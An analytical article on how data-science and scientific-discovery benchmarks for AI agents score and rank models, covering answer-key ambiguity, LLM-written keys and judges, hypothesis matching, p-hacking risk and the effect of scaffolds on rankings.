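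distance = √(½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M))

The sums run over the genes, and the distance is zero if the two distributions are identical. The prompt specifies the number of genes (the 1,000 most variable), the conversion to probabilities and the rounding to four decimal places. But the cells in the file come from the spleen, the small intestine, the lung and two groups of lymph nodes, not from blood. Qwen3-Coder used the lymph nodes in place of blood and got 0.1761, while the experts used the spleen and got 0.0668.

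Nie and colleagues describe the spleen as a common stand-in for blood and criticise the agent for not disclosing its own substitution. The spleen filters blood, so it is probably the better choice, but the question doesn't mention a substitution either. A biologist who got this question from a colleague would most likely reply that the blood samples were missing, and an agent that did the same would score zero.

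Even an agent that chose the spleen could miss the answer key if its software habits differed from the experts'. The prompt doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, or whether to pick the most variable genes across all the cells or only across the two tissues. If the experts used natural logarithms, the default in SciPy, the same data would give 0.0802 with base 2. That is a 20% gap, which exceeds the slight numerical tolerance DSGym allows.

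A loosely worded question can still have a fair answer key. The question about goblet cells, on which Claude Sonnet 4 used the wrong comparison group, requires a fold change "vs others" without defining the others. But it begins "For Goblet cells" and calls for dividing the average in the ileum by the sum of all the averages, so the natural reading is a comparison between parts of the gut, and the key seems fair.

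### When competent analysts disagree

People with the same data and the same question also reach different results. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn et al., 2018), 29 teams with a total of 61 analysts used the same records of football players and referees to test whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31.

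The teams had chosen different statistical models and 21 different combinations of control variables. The analysts' expertise and prior beliefs did not readily explain the spread, and neither did other analysts' ratings of the quality of the work.

If this study were turned into a benchmark question with 1.31 as the reference answer, nearly all the teams would fail under exact matching. If the key were "yes, significantly more likely", nine of the 29 would fail, although their peers did not judge their work worse. Something similar could happen on *DiscoveryBench*, where each reference hypothesis comes from one team's analysis. An agent that disagrees with the paper may have made a mistake, as with the freshwater fish, or another reasonable choice.

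Nie and colleagues chose tasks with one determinate answer because anyone can rerun such a task and get the same score without a judge. They acknowledge that much scientific work allows several valid interpretations, and they leave that work out of DSGym. For DSBio, the second expert's independent solution should also expose ambiguous questions.

The reply works well for questions that spell out the method, such as the one about gene groups whose answer is 19, but less well for the question about blood, which passed the same review. Two people with similar training may share a convention that the prompt never states, and so agree on an answer even though the prompt is incomplete.

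Two experts can agree on an answer that many others would reject. Suppose a question leaves open a choice with three defensible options, and 70% of experts would take the first, 20% the second and 10% the third. Two independent experts would agree, and the question would pass at the first attempt, with probability 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. On average, about 35% of other experts would disagree with the resulting answer key. Asking five experts instead of two would reveal many more of these splits, but DSBio's questions take specialists a long time to solve.

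Another approach is to accept several analyses. For *BLADE*, a benchmark of research questions and datasets from published science, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) collected independent analyses from experts. They compared the agent's decisions, including its choice of variables, data transformations and statistical model, with those the experts had made or considered justified. On the Titanic question, a key of this kind could accept both 28 and 36, provided the agent had made the order of its steps clear.

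This kind of key takes much more work to make, and *BLADE* covers only a dozen datasets. The key can also leave out a sound choice that none of the experts thought of. A program that compares an agent's analysis with a list of acceptable ones has to recognise the same decision in different code, which brings back some of the uncertainty that exact matching avoids.

### Keys that language models helped to write

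DataSciBench needs reference files for prompts that are often underspecified. In one prompt, the agent must take a table of 36 people with missing values, calculate the share of missing values in each column, select the rows with enough data, and save "your output" as missing_values_proportion.csv. The calculation and the selection produce two different tables, but the prompt names only one file. The agent must then fill in the missing weights "reasonably" from height and region, using a method it chooses.

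Zhang and colleagues made the reference files by running language models several times on each prompt and executing the resulting code. For the 167 prompts from BigCodeBench, the result also had to pass that benchmark's tests before a person checked it. For the other 55, which had no such tests, they used self-consistency, which means keeping the answer on which repeated attempts agree. Six of the paper's authors then checked the prompts, the checking code and the outputs, and discussed doubtful cases with each other.

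Repetition removes random slips but not habits, because a model that always handles outliers the same way will give matching answers every time. The same applies to DAEval, whose first answers came from three matching replies by one OpenAI agent. The human check is also weaker than the one for DSBio. The authors reviewed finished outputs instead of solving the task first, and a person looking at a plausible table may not think of other tables that would be just as good.

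A key made this way could favour the model that produced it, or related models. One DataSciBench check requires the agent's output to contain the same number of outliers as the reference. One common rule flags values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range outside the middle half of the data, and another flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean. In 1,000 rows of normally distributed data, the first rule flags about 7 values and the second about 3, so an agent that uses one rule fails if the reference model used the other.

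Zhang and colleagues don't name the models used to produce the keys when they describe the procedure, but an appendix suggests that GPT-4o may have been one of them. It lists problems that came up while they were generating the test cases. In one, they gave GPT-4o part of a well-known dataset about penguins, with some columns removed, and it still wrote code for the missing columns, apparently from memory. They fixed most of these problems by changing the prompts. If GPT-4o did help write the keys, it was graded partly against its own answers on DataSciBench, where it came first.

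Comparing the two groups of prompts gives a partial test for bias. BigCodeBench's tests give some protection against one model's habits, so a bias should show up mainly on the other 55 prompts. The table gives completion rates from the original 2025 results, with each model's rank among the 23 in brackets.

| Model | 167 BigCodeBench prompts (%) | 55 other prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.09 (1) | 17.89 (1) |
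| GPT-4-Turbo | 72.54 (4) | 17.36 (2) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.10 (5) | 17.35 (3) |
| o1-mini | 55.08 (8) | 15.43 (4) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 50.86 (10) | 13.56 (5) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 76.94 (2) | 13.53 (6) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.59 (3) | 11.12 (7) |

On the 55 prompts, the four OpenAI models take the first four places. On the BigCodeBench prompts, they come first, fourth, fifth and eighth. This could reflect a bias towards OpenAI's models, but the 55 prompts are also longer and harder, and OpenAI's models may have been better at long tasks. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which has no connection with OpenAI, also climbs five places. Settling the question would require generating the 55 keys again with models from other companies and checking whether the ranking changes.

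DataSciBench tests GPT-4o-mini even though that model also chose which properties of each output to check and marks the plots. The four OpenAI models received the four highest average marks for plots, from 2.87 to 3.91 out of 5, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 2.14.

Those marks are hard to interpret as quality because the marking instructions require the judge to check whether colours, marker styles, line thickness and proportions match the reference image. In one example, CodeLlama-13B drew a bar chart with the right data, labels and colours but lost a point because the chart's shape differed from the reference, which no user would care about. The judge measures resemblance to one picture, so a model with the same plotting habits as the reference has an advantage even if the judge is impartial. Zhang and colleagues concede that this part of the evaluation may lack precision, but its tiny weight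 limits the effect on the final score.

### A judge checked on weak answers

Marking a number right or wrong should be much easier for a language model than comparing two pictures. Jing and colleagues tested GPT-4o, the judge in *DSBench*, on 100 answers by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Human reviewers agreed with all 100 verdicts.

This is good evidence that the judge works on answers like GPT-3.5's. But GPT-3.5 got only about 20% of the questions right, so about 80 of the 100 answers were wrong, and most of those were probably wrong by a wide margin, which makes them easy to reject. With only about 20 correct answers, the test is much weaker evidence of how often the judge rejects correct ones. Even if the judge accepted all 20, its true error rate on correct answers could be as high as 14% (the upper 95% confidence limit). At that rate, an agent that solved 90% of the questions would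 score about 77%.

ChatGPT agent later scored 89.9%, which suggests that the problem is smaller than this. If the judge rejected 14% of correct answers, an agent would hardly ever score above 86%. This assumes that OpenAI used the same judge and that the judge rarely accepts wrong answers.

Stronger agents also more often get the calculation right but then give the result in thousands instead of units, round it differently, or report a cost as a negative number. The judge's prompt requires a clear answer rather than a description of the calculation, but leaves everything else, including units, rounding and signs, to the judge. Testing the judge on 100 answers from a strong agent, including many near misses, would now be far more useful than the original test.

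In the 2024 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.01% on the analysis questions without a scaffold, while Llama 3 8B, a small open model, scored 16.95% in the same set-up. Claude probably wasn't that much worse at reading a spreadsheet. It may have described how to solve the problems without giving final answers, in which case the judge was right to reject its replies. Those replies took 668 seconds on average, so there may also have been a technical problem. The published check of the judge included no answers by Claude, so it can't rule out a judging error.

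### Judging a hypothesis

The judge in *DiscoveryBench* has the hardest task, because it has to compare the meaning of whole sentences. The hypothesis match score also multiplies the judge's verdicts, so small errors compound. If the judge gave an average of 0.95 for each of three parts that matched perfectly, a flawless answer would score about 86 out of 100.

A simple way to look for this problem is to submit the reference hypothesis as if it were an agent's answer. Any shortfall from 100 must come from the judge. It would be nearly as simple to check that a reworded reference still scores close to 100 and that a version with the direction of the effect reversed scores zero. The results should appear next to every published score, because an agent with 34 points is further from the top of a scale that ends at 100 than of one that ends at 86.

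Many recent *DiscoveryBench* scores depend on one judge. Gliozzo and colleagues followed AstaBench's procedure and used its default judge, GPT-4o, for all their experiments. Their run of the standard ReAct agent scored about the same as similar agents on the public leaderboard, so the judge seems consistent across teams. This doesn't show that the judge is accurate, because one that is always too strict about relationships would give every team the same wrong impression of where agents fail.

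Presentation can also affect scores, even when the same judge marks every agent. Gliozzo and colleagues' framework makes the agent put its conclusion in a short-answer field, separate from the evidence. A ReAct agent may place the same conclusion within a long reply, which is harder to split into context, variables and relationship. Their agent scored 37.27 against the previous best of 33.7, and part of that 3.6-point gain could come from answers that are easier to mark. They ran each version of their agent at least five times, which averages out random variation but would not remove this effect.

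Some questions give away the answer, which makes the judge's score almost meaningless. In *GenoMAS*, Liu, Li and Wang (2025) tested a system of cooperating agents for gene analysis on the 20 public biology tasks in *DiscoveryBench* and found that nine of the questions contain the answer. A model that did no analysis scored about 70, because a fluent restatement of the question matches most of the reference hypothesis. In the 2024 results, the best agent scored 0% in biology. The model, the judge and the version of the formula may all have contributed to this difference, and together they can evidently affect the score more than whether an agent analysed the data.

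Liu and colleagues dropped the nine tasks and reported results on the other 11, averaging the scores from three runs of the judge. All the agents in the table used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write code, and the same judge scored them.

| Agent | Average score on 11 tasks |
|---|---|
| GenoMAS without code review | 30.3 |
| GenoMAS | 29.4 |
| Agent that debugs its own code | 13.6 |
| GenoMAS without guided planning | 11.1 |
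| *DiscoveryBench*'s own coding agent | 8.1 |
| Model that does no analysis | 1.5 |

The 1.5 in the last row is low because Liu and colleagues selected the 11 tasks on which the model without analysis had failed. On some of these tasks, that model may have given a fair answer that the judge marked too harshly.

With 11 tasks, one complete match is worth 9.1 points. GenoMAS's lead of 15.8 points over the agent that debugs its own code is therefore less than two complete matches, and a few doubtful verdicts on partly correct hypotheses could change it considerably. Running the judge three times reduces the effect of random variation in its verdicts, but if it misreads a particular reference hypothesis, it will probably do so all three times.

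## Does any of these benchmarks test hypothesis generation?

*DiscoveryBench* scores an agent's hypothesis by comparing it with one that is already known. An agent can earn full marks only by matching that hypothesis, so the benchmark is a questionable test of whether agents can come up with ideas of their own. Part of the confusion arises because people use "hypothesis generation" for several different abilities.

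Suppose a hospital gives an analyst five years of admission records. If a manager asks how long patients admitted on a Saturday stay on average, the analyst only has to answer a set question. A broader question, such as how the day of admission matters, leaves the analyst to find the relationship, perhaps that Saturday patients stay a day longer. The analyst goes further by proposing an explanation, and might suspect that these patients wait until Monday for a scan, although nobody mentioned scans. The analyst then has to test this idea in a way that could prove it wrong, for example by checking whether Saturday patients who needed no scan also stayed longer, and whether the pattern holds in a year of data that wasn't used to find it.

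### Answering and recovering

DSBench, DataSciBench and DSGym all give the agent a question rather than requiring it to propose one. This includes the DSGym questions that an expert found by exploring a dataset.

The prediction tasks in DSBench and DSGym leave more choices to the agent. It might guess that customers who phoned the help desk twice are likely to cancel, add that as a variable and keep it if the predictions improve. This is a small hypothesis test, and relying on patterns that appear in the training data only by chance lowers the score on held-out data. But the agent submits predictions without explaining why customers leave, so the score can't show whether it understands the reason.

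In *DiscoveryBench*, the agent gets a goal in which one part of a finding is missing. Majumder and colleagues ensured that each goal leads to only one answer, the reference hypothesis, so the benchmark tests whether an agent can recover a known finding. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) classifies it similarly, listing its input as data plus a goal and its output as a single hypothesis, while DSBench takes a question plus data and requires code or a number.

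Majumder and colleagues can reasonably defend this design because the agent still has to search, especially when the hidden part is a variable or a context. In the 62-column file from the US longitudinal surveys, if the question names the outcome, there are 61 candidates for one hidden explanatory variable and 1,830 possible pairs for two. The agent also has to match the wording of the goal to the columns, for instance by realising that "land use" corresponds to a column about habitat type, and choose a suitable method. The argument is much weaker when the hidden part is the relationship. In the college-degree task, for example, the agent has little more to find than the direction of the comparison.

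Some of the reference hypotheses never appeared in a paper, but the agent still has to recover what the team found rather than propose a hypothesis of its own.

The best argument for a single target is that it makes scoring repeatable. Two laboratories can run the same task and score their agents' answers against the same sentence. If any true and interesting claim could earn credit, someone would have to decide whether each new claim is true and interesting.

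### What a single target costs

A version of the college-degree task could ask which background factor affects degree completion more for women than for men, with socioeconomic status as the reference answer. If the mother's education also affects completion more for women, an agent could correctly report that instead. The match score from the 2024 preprint would give it about 67, because it has the right context, the right relationship and two of the three variables. An agent that named the number of siblings, for which the claim is false, would also get about 67, because the scoring compares the agent's answer with the reference answer and never checks the data.

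An agent that departs further from the reference, for example by finding that the difference between women and men exists only in rural areas, scores zero because the context no longer matches. This holds even if the finding is true, new and more useful than the reference.

The paper's formal definition of a hypothesis does include a procedure that takes a hypothesis and a dataset and returns "supported" or "unsupported". The benchmark's makers checked their reference hypotheses in a similar way, but nobody runs such a procedure on the agents' answers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, nevertheless describes *DiscoveryBench* as grading whether the supplied data support a hypothesis. A benchmark that did this would give the two agents above different scores.

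*PersonaScienceBench* notes that even when an answer matches, the score does not verify that the agent carried out the analysis correctly.

*PersonaScienceBench* adapts 200 tasks from five benchmarks, 40 of them from DiscoveryBench. The agent first has to present its plan to a simulated researcher, who can ask for clarification before approving it. The agent then runs the analysis and reports its evidence, and the researcher can request a revision. Human reviewers could examine the resulting record of how the agent worked.

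All 32 of the benchmark's social science and humanities tasks come from DiscoveryBench, so its results include some of the few scores for a late-2026 model on such tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 15.0 on them when the simulated researcher had no particular personality, and between 16.9 and 19.6 with four different personalities. These figures are not comparable with o3's 33.7 in AstaBench because GPT-6 Astra ran at low reasoning effort and the scoring differed slightly. The scores show that a strong model often failed to match the reference even with a reviewer to consult, but not how many of its other hypotheses were false and how many were true but different.

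### Chance findings

If two quantities are unrelated, a significance test at the 5% level will still find a relationship 5% of the time. With 20 independent tests of unrelated quantities, the probability of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. An analyst who runs all 20 and reports only the one that "worked" is p-hacking, whether or not there was any intention to mislead. One remedy is a stricter threshold. Dividing 5% by the number of tests gives 0.25% for each, which brings the overall probability back to just under 5%. Another is to repeat the winning test on new data.

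The problem grows with the number of tests, and agents can run a great many. The 62 columns in the survey file form 1,891 pairs. If none of the pairs were related, about 95 would pass a significance test at the 5% level. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that agents make publishable positive results very easy to produce, while scientific publishing already neglects negative ones. It proposes using agents to look for evidence against a hypothesis instead.

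None of the four benchmarks penalises p-hacking directly. On *DiscoveryBench*, an agent could test every pair of columns, pick the result that best fits the question and score 100 if it matches the reference. A chance finding will usually lose points, but only because it differs from the reference, and a true finding that differs loses just as many. Majumder and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not rule out p-hacking in discoveries from very large datasets. They ask people not to use the benchmark to train models that would make the problem worse.

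*Inference after coding agents* (2026) accepts that agents show some caution about chance findings without being told to, but argues that this caution provides no statistical guarantee. The paper proposes rerunning the agent on subsamples of the data to estimate how much more likely it is to select an analysis when the result looks favourable, then using that estimate to correct the reported p-value. Being able to rerun the analysis from scratch is an advantage of studying agents, because a human researcher can't forget the first analysis and start again. A benchmark could use the same technique to measure how selective each agent is.

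Even a single test can go wrong if the method is unsuitable. In an example from *Fisher-R1* (2026), GPT-5.4 noticed outliers in the data but still fitted an ordinary linear regression, which led to a false discovery. The paper's tasks have an answer key for the method and the p-value as well as the conclusion, so they can show when a correct conclusion came from the wrong test. But each task starts from a scientific question that the agent didn't choose.

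### Scoring the evidence for a claim

*TruthInsightBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the single target almost entirely. Its 40 tasks come from 40 published studies in ten fields, including physics, chemistry and neuroscience. The agent receives the data and a neutral research objective, but not the study's conclusions, expected values or method, and decides for itself what to claim. A language model then scores each claim on 29 items, most of them about the evidence the agent produced. The agent gets no credit for a check it proposed but never ran, and a well-supported null result can score as high as a positive one.

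Yang and colleagues tested four coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, all running the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Total scores ranged only from 58.4 to 60.3 out of 100, but the agents did far better on some aspects than on others.

| Aspect of a claim | Points available | Share earned by the four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a reader can trace and reproduce | 45 | 78–81% |
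| Stability under other samples, methods or settings | 15 | 9–14% |
| Controls and competing explanations | 15 | 11–16% |
| Confirmation on independent data | 10 | 0–0.4% |
| Novelty | 10 | 83–87% |
| A clear way to prove the claim wrong | 5 | 29–33% |

The agents were good at running and documenting an analysis but poor at trying to disprove their own conclusions. In one task, measurements of how long electrons take to leave a molecule contain sharp spikes that look like a new physical effect but could be a by-product of how the curve was interpolated. An analyst could find out by using another interpolation method, but the agents usually omitted this kind of check. The near-zero result for independent data is partly due to the benchmark, since some tasks have no second dataset, but the agents also rarely set aside part of the data when they could have.

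One item gives credit for checking directly for false positives by running the method on data with no signal, such as a table with shuffled labels. It is worth only 3 of the 100 points for each claim. An agent's task score weights its best claim at 60% and its next best at 20%, so skipping the check on both lowers the score by 2.4 points. Other items also discourage p-hacking by rewarding confirmation on separate data and honest reporting of failed tests.

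The high marks for novelty may partly reflect rediscovery of the original study's main result, because the judge compares a claim with literature from before that study. The total also includes up to 10 points for matching two findings of the study and up to 10 for making several good claims. The agents' evidence accounts for only 43 to 45 points of their totals. Even if they earned every point for making several claims, each must have averaged at least 4.7 of the 10 points for matching the study. So the agents recovered a fair share of the known findings without being given a question. The studies date from 2018 to 2024, so the model may have read some of them in training.

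This openness means that *TruthInsightBench* cannot firmly establish whether a claim is true. Its scores depend on a single language-model judge, which Yang and colleagues have not yet calibrated against human experts. They ran each agent once per task, using a mid-range model with extended reasoning switched off. Stronger models might run many more controls, so the results are better evidence about this model than about agents in general.

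Chen, Liu and Yang (2026), in *StatefulDiscovery*, took a similar approach, removing the questions from 40 existing benchmark tasks, including six from DiscoveryBench. They asked agents to find whatever the data supported, using at most 40 code runs. A judge model gives each claim two scores from 1 to 5, one for how well the evidence supports it and one for how much it adds to a basic first analysis. A correct average scores high on the first but low on the second, while a bold explanation may do the reverse.

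However, the judge receives only the claim and its supporting evidence, not the other analyses the agent tried. A high mark for support therefore does not rule out p-hacking, because if the agent ran 40 tests and reported the best one, the evidence could look as strong as if it had run only one.

### Verifying an analysis, then proposing an explanation

In *DISCERN*, Huang and colleagues put testing hypotheses in level 2 and proposing them in level 3. Level 1 concerns faulty and clean data. Level 2 has 102 tasks in which the agent runs an assigned analysis, often with a trap in the data, the statistics or the software. In one task, the agent has to find the stretches of DNA that carry a particular chemical mark. The program looks for narrow peaks by default, but this mark covers broad regions. With that setting, the program runs without an error and returns a list that looks complete but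 breaks up the regions and understates their total length.

The score is the average of four marks, for getting a correct result, recognising the trap, responding with a suitable method and drawing a conclusion no stronger than the evidence allows. The eight models earned perfect scores in 34.2% of evaluations. In 425 evaluations the model got full credit for recognising the trap, but in 126 of these it got only half credit for its conclusion. A benchmark that only checked whether the report contained a warning would miss these weaker conclusions.

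In level 3, the agent reads a summary of evidence and can propose a hypothesis or decline to. Some of the 22 summaries contain results that contradict the model's earlier predictions. In some of those, Huang and colleagues had altered a well-known relationship so that a model cannot simply repeat the textbook answer. Three other models criticise each hypothesis over three rounds, and the agent can reply or revise it. A judge model then marks the use of evidence, the reasoning and the novelty, and the researchers review the result.

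One of about 170 level 3 evaluations (0.6%) received a perfect score. Of the 94 hypotheses the models proposed, 44 got no credit for novelty.

| Model | Level 3 score | Hypotheses proposed | Average novelty of those (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8 | 1 of 20 | 67 |
| GLM-5.3 | 71.1 | 15 of 22 | 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.0 | 4 of 22 | 42 |
| Kimi K3 | 69.1 | 16 of 21 | 31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 63.1 | 14 of 22 | 29 |
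| Claude Opus 5 | 63.0 | 17 of 21 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.4 | 12 of 22 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.0 | 15 of 22 | 13 |

The model with the highest score proposed one hypothesis. A model that declines to propose one for a good reason is scored on its reasoning and use of evidence but not on novelty, so declining can score higher than proposing an unoriginal idea. This scoring is defensible, because a scientist who says the evidence is too thin may be right. But GPT-6 Astra declined every time the evidence contradicted its expectations, which looks more like habit than judgement. The models rank very differently by total novelty credit. Claude Opus 5 earned the equivalent of about seven fully novel hypotheses, and GPT-6 Astra less than one. Someone choosing a model to suggest research ideas should look at the last two columns before the score.

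Level 3 provides summaries of evidence from earlier analyses instead of raw data. It is also small, and no experiment has confirmed any of the hypotheses. Zhong and colleagues gave up even more to build a larger benchmark, HypoArena, which has 988 written descriptions of unexplained situations, such as a series of server errors, with the experts' conclusions removed. A judge model compares two sets of hypotheses at a time. Three models ranked above the reference hypotheses drawn from the experts' documents. This is evidence that models can propose plausible explanations, but HypoArena doesn't test whether the preferred explanations are correct.

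### Hypotheses that an experiment can check

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) comes closest to testing both whether an agent can propose hypotheses from raw data and whether those hypotheses are true. In its benchmark, OpenHypBench, the agent gets a table with 1 to 10 million rows and 53 to 65 columns, and the name of an outcome. It isn't told which columns matter or how many relationships to look for. The researchers planted 351 relationships across 15 such tasks and added decoys, which are columns that vary with a real cause but have no effect of their own.

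The data come from a simulation whose equations the agent never sees, so the evaluator can test the agent's claims by experiment. For example, an agent might claim that customers who last bought something more than 47 days ago are six percentage points more likely to leave. The evaluator sets the time since last purchase to values on either side of 47 days, recalculates everything that depends on it and compares how many customers leave. The claim's direction and conditions must be right, and the claimed size must be within 10% of the true effect.

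The score, F1, combines precision (the share of the agent's distinct claims that pass) with recall (the share of planted relationships it finds). A true claim counts towards precision even if nobody planted it, whereas DiscoveryBench penalizes true claims that differ from the expected answer. The best agent had a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.51, for an F1 of 0.49, while the strongest alternative reached 0.35. In most of the failed claims, the agent had identified a relevant column but got the shape of the relationship or the conditions wrong.

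Precision penalises all false claims, including chance findings, but chance is a minor risk in tables this large. When a million rows are split into two equal groups, chance rarely produces a difference of more than 0.2 percentage points. The decoys are a greater risk, so the benchmark tests causal reasoning more than resistance to p-hacking. Chance findings would be far more common in a version with a few hundred rows, and the same evaluator could still detect them.

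However, the relationships are invented, as in DiscoveryBench's synthetic tasks. The column names and typical values come from real public datasets, but a language model proposed the mechanisms, so even a perfect agent would learn nothing new about customers or patients. The evaluator can check every claim only because the researchers wrote the equations behind the data, and no one knows the equations behind a real hospital's records.

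## Why does the same model score and rank so differently from one benchmark to another?

The makers of all four benchmarks tested GPT-4o. Its scores range from about 7 to 92.

| Test | GPT-4o's score | What the number means | Scaffold | Version of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSBench, analysis | 34.12 | Questions answered correctly (%) | AutoGen | 13 May 2024 |
| DataSciBench | 64.51 | Weighted score, mostly partial credit | The benchmark's own | 13 May 2024 |
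| DiscoveryBench, real tasks | 15.5 | Average match with the reference hypothesis | CodeGen | No date in the main text |
| DAEval, in DSGym | 92.26 | Questions answered correctly (%) | DSGym's own | No date in the main text |
| QRData, in DSGym | 60.24 | Same | Same | Same |
| DSBio, in DSGym | 33.33 | Same | Same | Same |
| DABStep hard, in DSGym | 7.41 | Same | Same | Same |

DSBench and DataSciBench score on different scales, so the fact that one score is nearly twice the other means nothing. Both used the same version of the model, so an update by OpenAI can't explain the difference either. The last four rows share a scale, a scaffold and a scoring rule, so their 85-point range comes from the questions.

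Harder questions lower every model's score, which does no harm to a comparison as long as the models keep their order. Often they don't.

### Models that change places

Five models appear in both the DSBench and DataSciBench papers. One of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 6.01% on DSBench's analysis questions, the lowest result of any model in any set-up. The same version scored 52.29 on DataSciBench, which put it fifth of 23 models and close to GPT-4-Turbo.

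| Model | DSBench analysis, no scaffold (%) | DataSciBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.11 | 64.51 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 25.97 | 54.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.82 | 54.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.95 | 3.33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.01 | 52.29 |

Llama 3 8B beat Claude by 11 points on one benchmark and lost to it by 49 on the other. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores is still 0.9, because these two models ranked at the bottom on both benchmarks and were the only ones to change places. Two benchmarks can therefore produce similar rankings overall but very different results for the one model a buyer is considering.

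Model rankings also change within DSGym, where the scaffold and the scoring rule stay fixed. GPT-4o beat GPT-5.1 (high reasoning effort) on DAEval, by 92.26% to 89.50%, but lost to it on DABStep's hard questions, by 7.41% to 13.23%. The DAEval gap is 5 questions out of 181, which could easily be luck, so it is safest to treat the models as level there. The DABStep gap is 22 questions out of 378, so GPT-5.1 is probably better on that benchmark, although many of its questions are variants of each other.

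The scores that Nie and colleagues published for their eleven larger entries (two of them GPT-5.1 at different effort levels) give these Spearman correlations:

| | DAEval | QRData | DABStep hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRData | 0.73 | | |
| DABStep hard | 0.31 | 0.45 | |
| DSBio | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

With eleven entries, a correlation below about 0.6 could be due to chance. Only DAEval and QRData, the two sets of short general questions, clearly rank the models alike. The other correlations can shift a lot when one model is removed. For example, GPT-4o came second on DAEval and last on DABStep's hard questions, and leaving it out raises the correlation between the two from 0.31 to 0.65.

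Xu and colleagues report results for the same twelve models on three of the benchmarks. The table shows six of these models, with each one's rank among the twelve in brackets.

| Model | DiscoveryBench | DABStep hard (%) | DataSciBench success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciDisco-14B | 35.2 (1) | 9.3 (5) | 56.2 (5) |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 34.7 (2) | 4.8 (7) | 59.5 (4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.3 (3) | 12.2 (4) | 60.8 (3) |
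| DeepAnalyze-8B | 25.9 (5) | 32.8 (1) | 46.8 (6) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.2 (8) | 19.8 (2) | 67.6 (1) |
| GPT-4o | 13.2 (10) | 6.1 (6) | 66.3 (2) |

Across all twelve models, DABStep hard and DataSciBench correlate at 0.76, DiscoveryBench and DABStep hard at 0.54, and DiscoveryBench and DataSciBench at 0.41. GPT-4o's scores on DABStep and DataSciBench match figures other teams had already published, so the table probably mixes runs from different scaffolds. Without GPT-4o, the correlation between DiscoveryBench and DataSciBench rises from 0.41 to 0.63. Neither set of results includes the strongest models of late 2026.

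### The scaffold

*DSBench* has the most direct evidence about scaffolds, because it reports several models in up to three set-ups on the same 466 questions.

| Model | No scaffold (%) | AutoGen (%) | Code Interpreter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.11 | 34.12 | 23.82 |
| GPT-4 | 25.97 | 30.69 | 26.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.82 | 28.11 | 17.81 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.39 | 20.82 | 11.16 |
| Llama 3 70B | 23.39 | 21.89 | not tested |
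| Llama 3 8B | 16.95 | 10.73 | not tested |

Without a scaffold, the model received the workbook as text in its prompt and couldn't run code. AutoGen gave it the file locations and a place to run Python. Code Interpreter is OpenAI's tool for running code on uploaded files.

With AutoGen, GPT-4o scored 6 points higher than without it, while Llama 3 8B scored 6 points lower. A weak model may lose track of a long exchange that a strong one can use to correct its mistakes. With Code Interpreter, GPT-4 overtook GPT-4o by only 12 questions, which may be luck, but GPT-4o answered 48 fewer questions correctly than it did with AutoGen.

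The effect can be much larger on long tasks. Zhang, Fan and colleagues, who trained DeepAnalyze-8B, list DABStep results for two models, each in two scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 9.26% of the hard questions with ReAct and 28.04% with I2I-Agent, a specialised scaffold. DeepSeek-V3 answered 5.56% with ReAct and 16.40% with Open Data Scientist, another specialised scaffold. A 2024 model in a specialised scaffold therefore scored twice as high as GPT-5.1 did in DSGym's plain one.

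Two studies from other fields suggest that a better scaffold doesn't help every model equally, so a reader can't recover the ranking of the models by subtracting the scaffold's effect. One of them, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), examined nine comparisons, each of two models run with the same two scaffolds on a software repair test. In six, one scaffold's advantage over the other differed significantly between the models. In one of the nine, the better scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the worse one for GPT-4o.

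*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) varied only the agent's strategy on 15 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o solved between 6 and 10 of them depending on the strategy. It tied with Claude Haiku under one strategy, tied with Claude Sonnet under another, and came last under ReAct. Fifteen tasks are far too few to rank three models, but the experiment does show that changing the strategy alone can change their order.

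One reason is that different scaffolds push a model towards different ways of working. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) studied this on CORE-Bench, where agents rerun the code behind published papers. It reports that agents fixed problems directly 82% of the time in the Codex CLI scaffold and 49% of the time in the CORE-Agent scaffold. Most of CORE-Agent's lower accuracy came from failures that followed when it fell back on other methods.

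Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated the size of the problem for 22 agent benchmarks. They split the variation in scores into parts and ask how well a ranking of models would hold up with new tasks and new scaffolds. For a benchmark with *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds,

reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(t × s))

where M is the variance between models that persists everywhere, T measures how far particular tasks favour particular models, S measures how far particular scaffolds favour particular models, and E is the remaining noise. A reliability of 1 means that the ranking would repeat perfectly.

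Suppose M and S are both 1, T is 2 and E is 3.3. A benchmark with 100 tasks and one scaffold has a reliability of 0.49. With 1,000 tasks and one scaffold, reliability is still only 0.50, because adding tasks doesn't reduce S. With 100 tasks and four scaffolds, it is 0.78.

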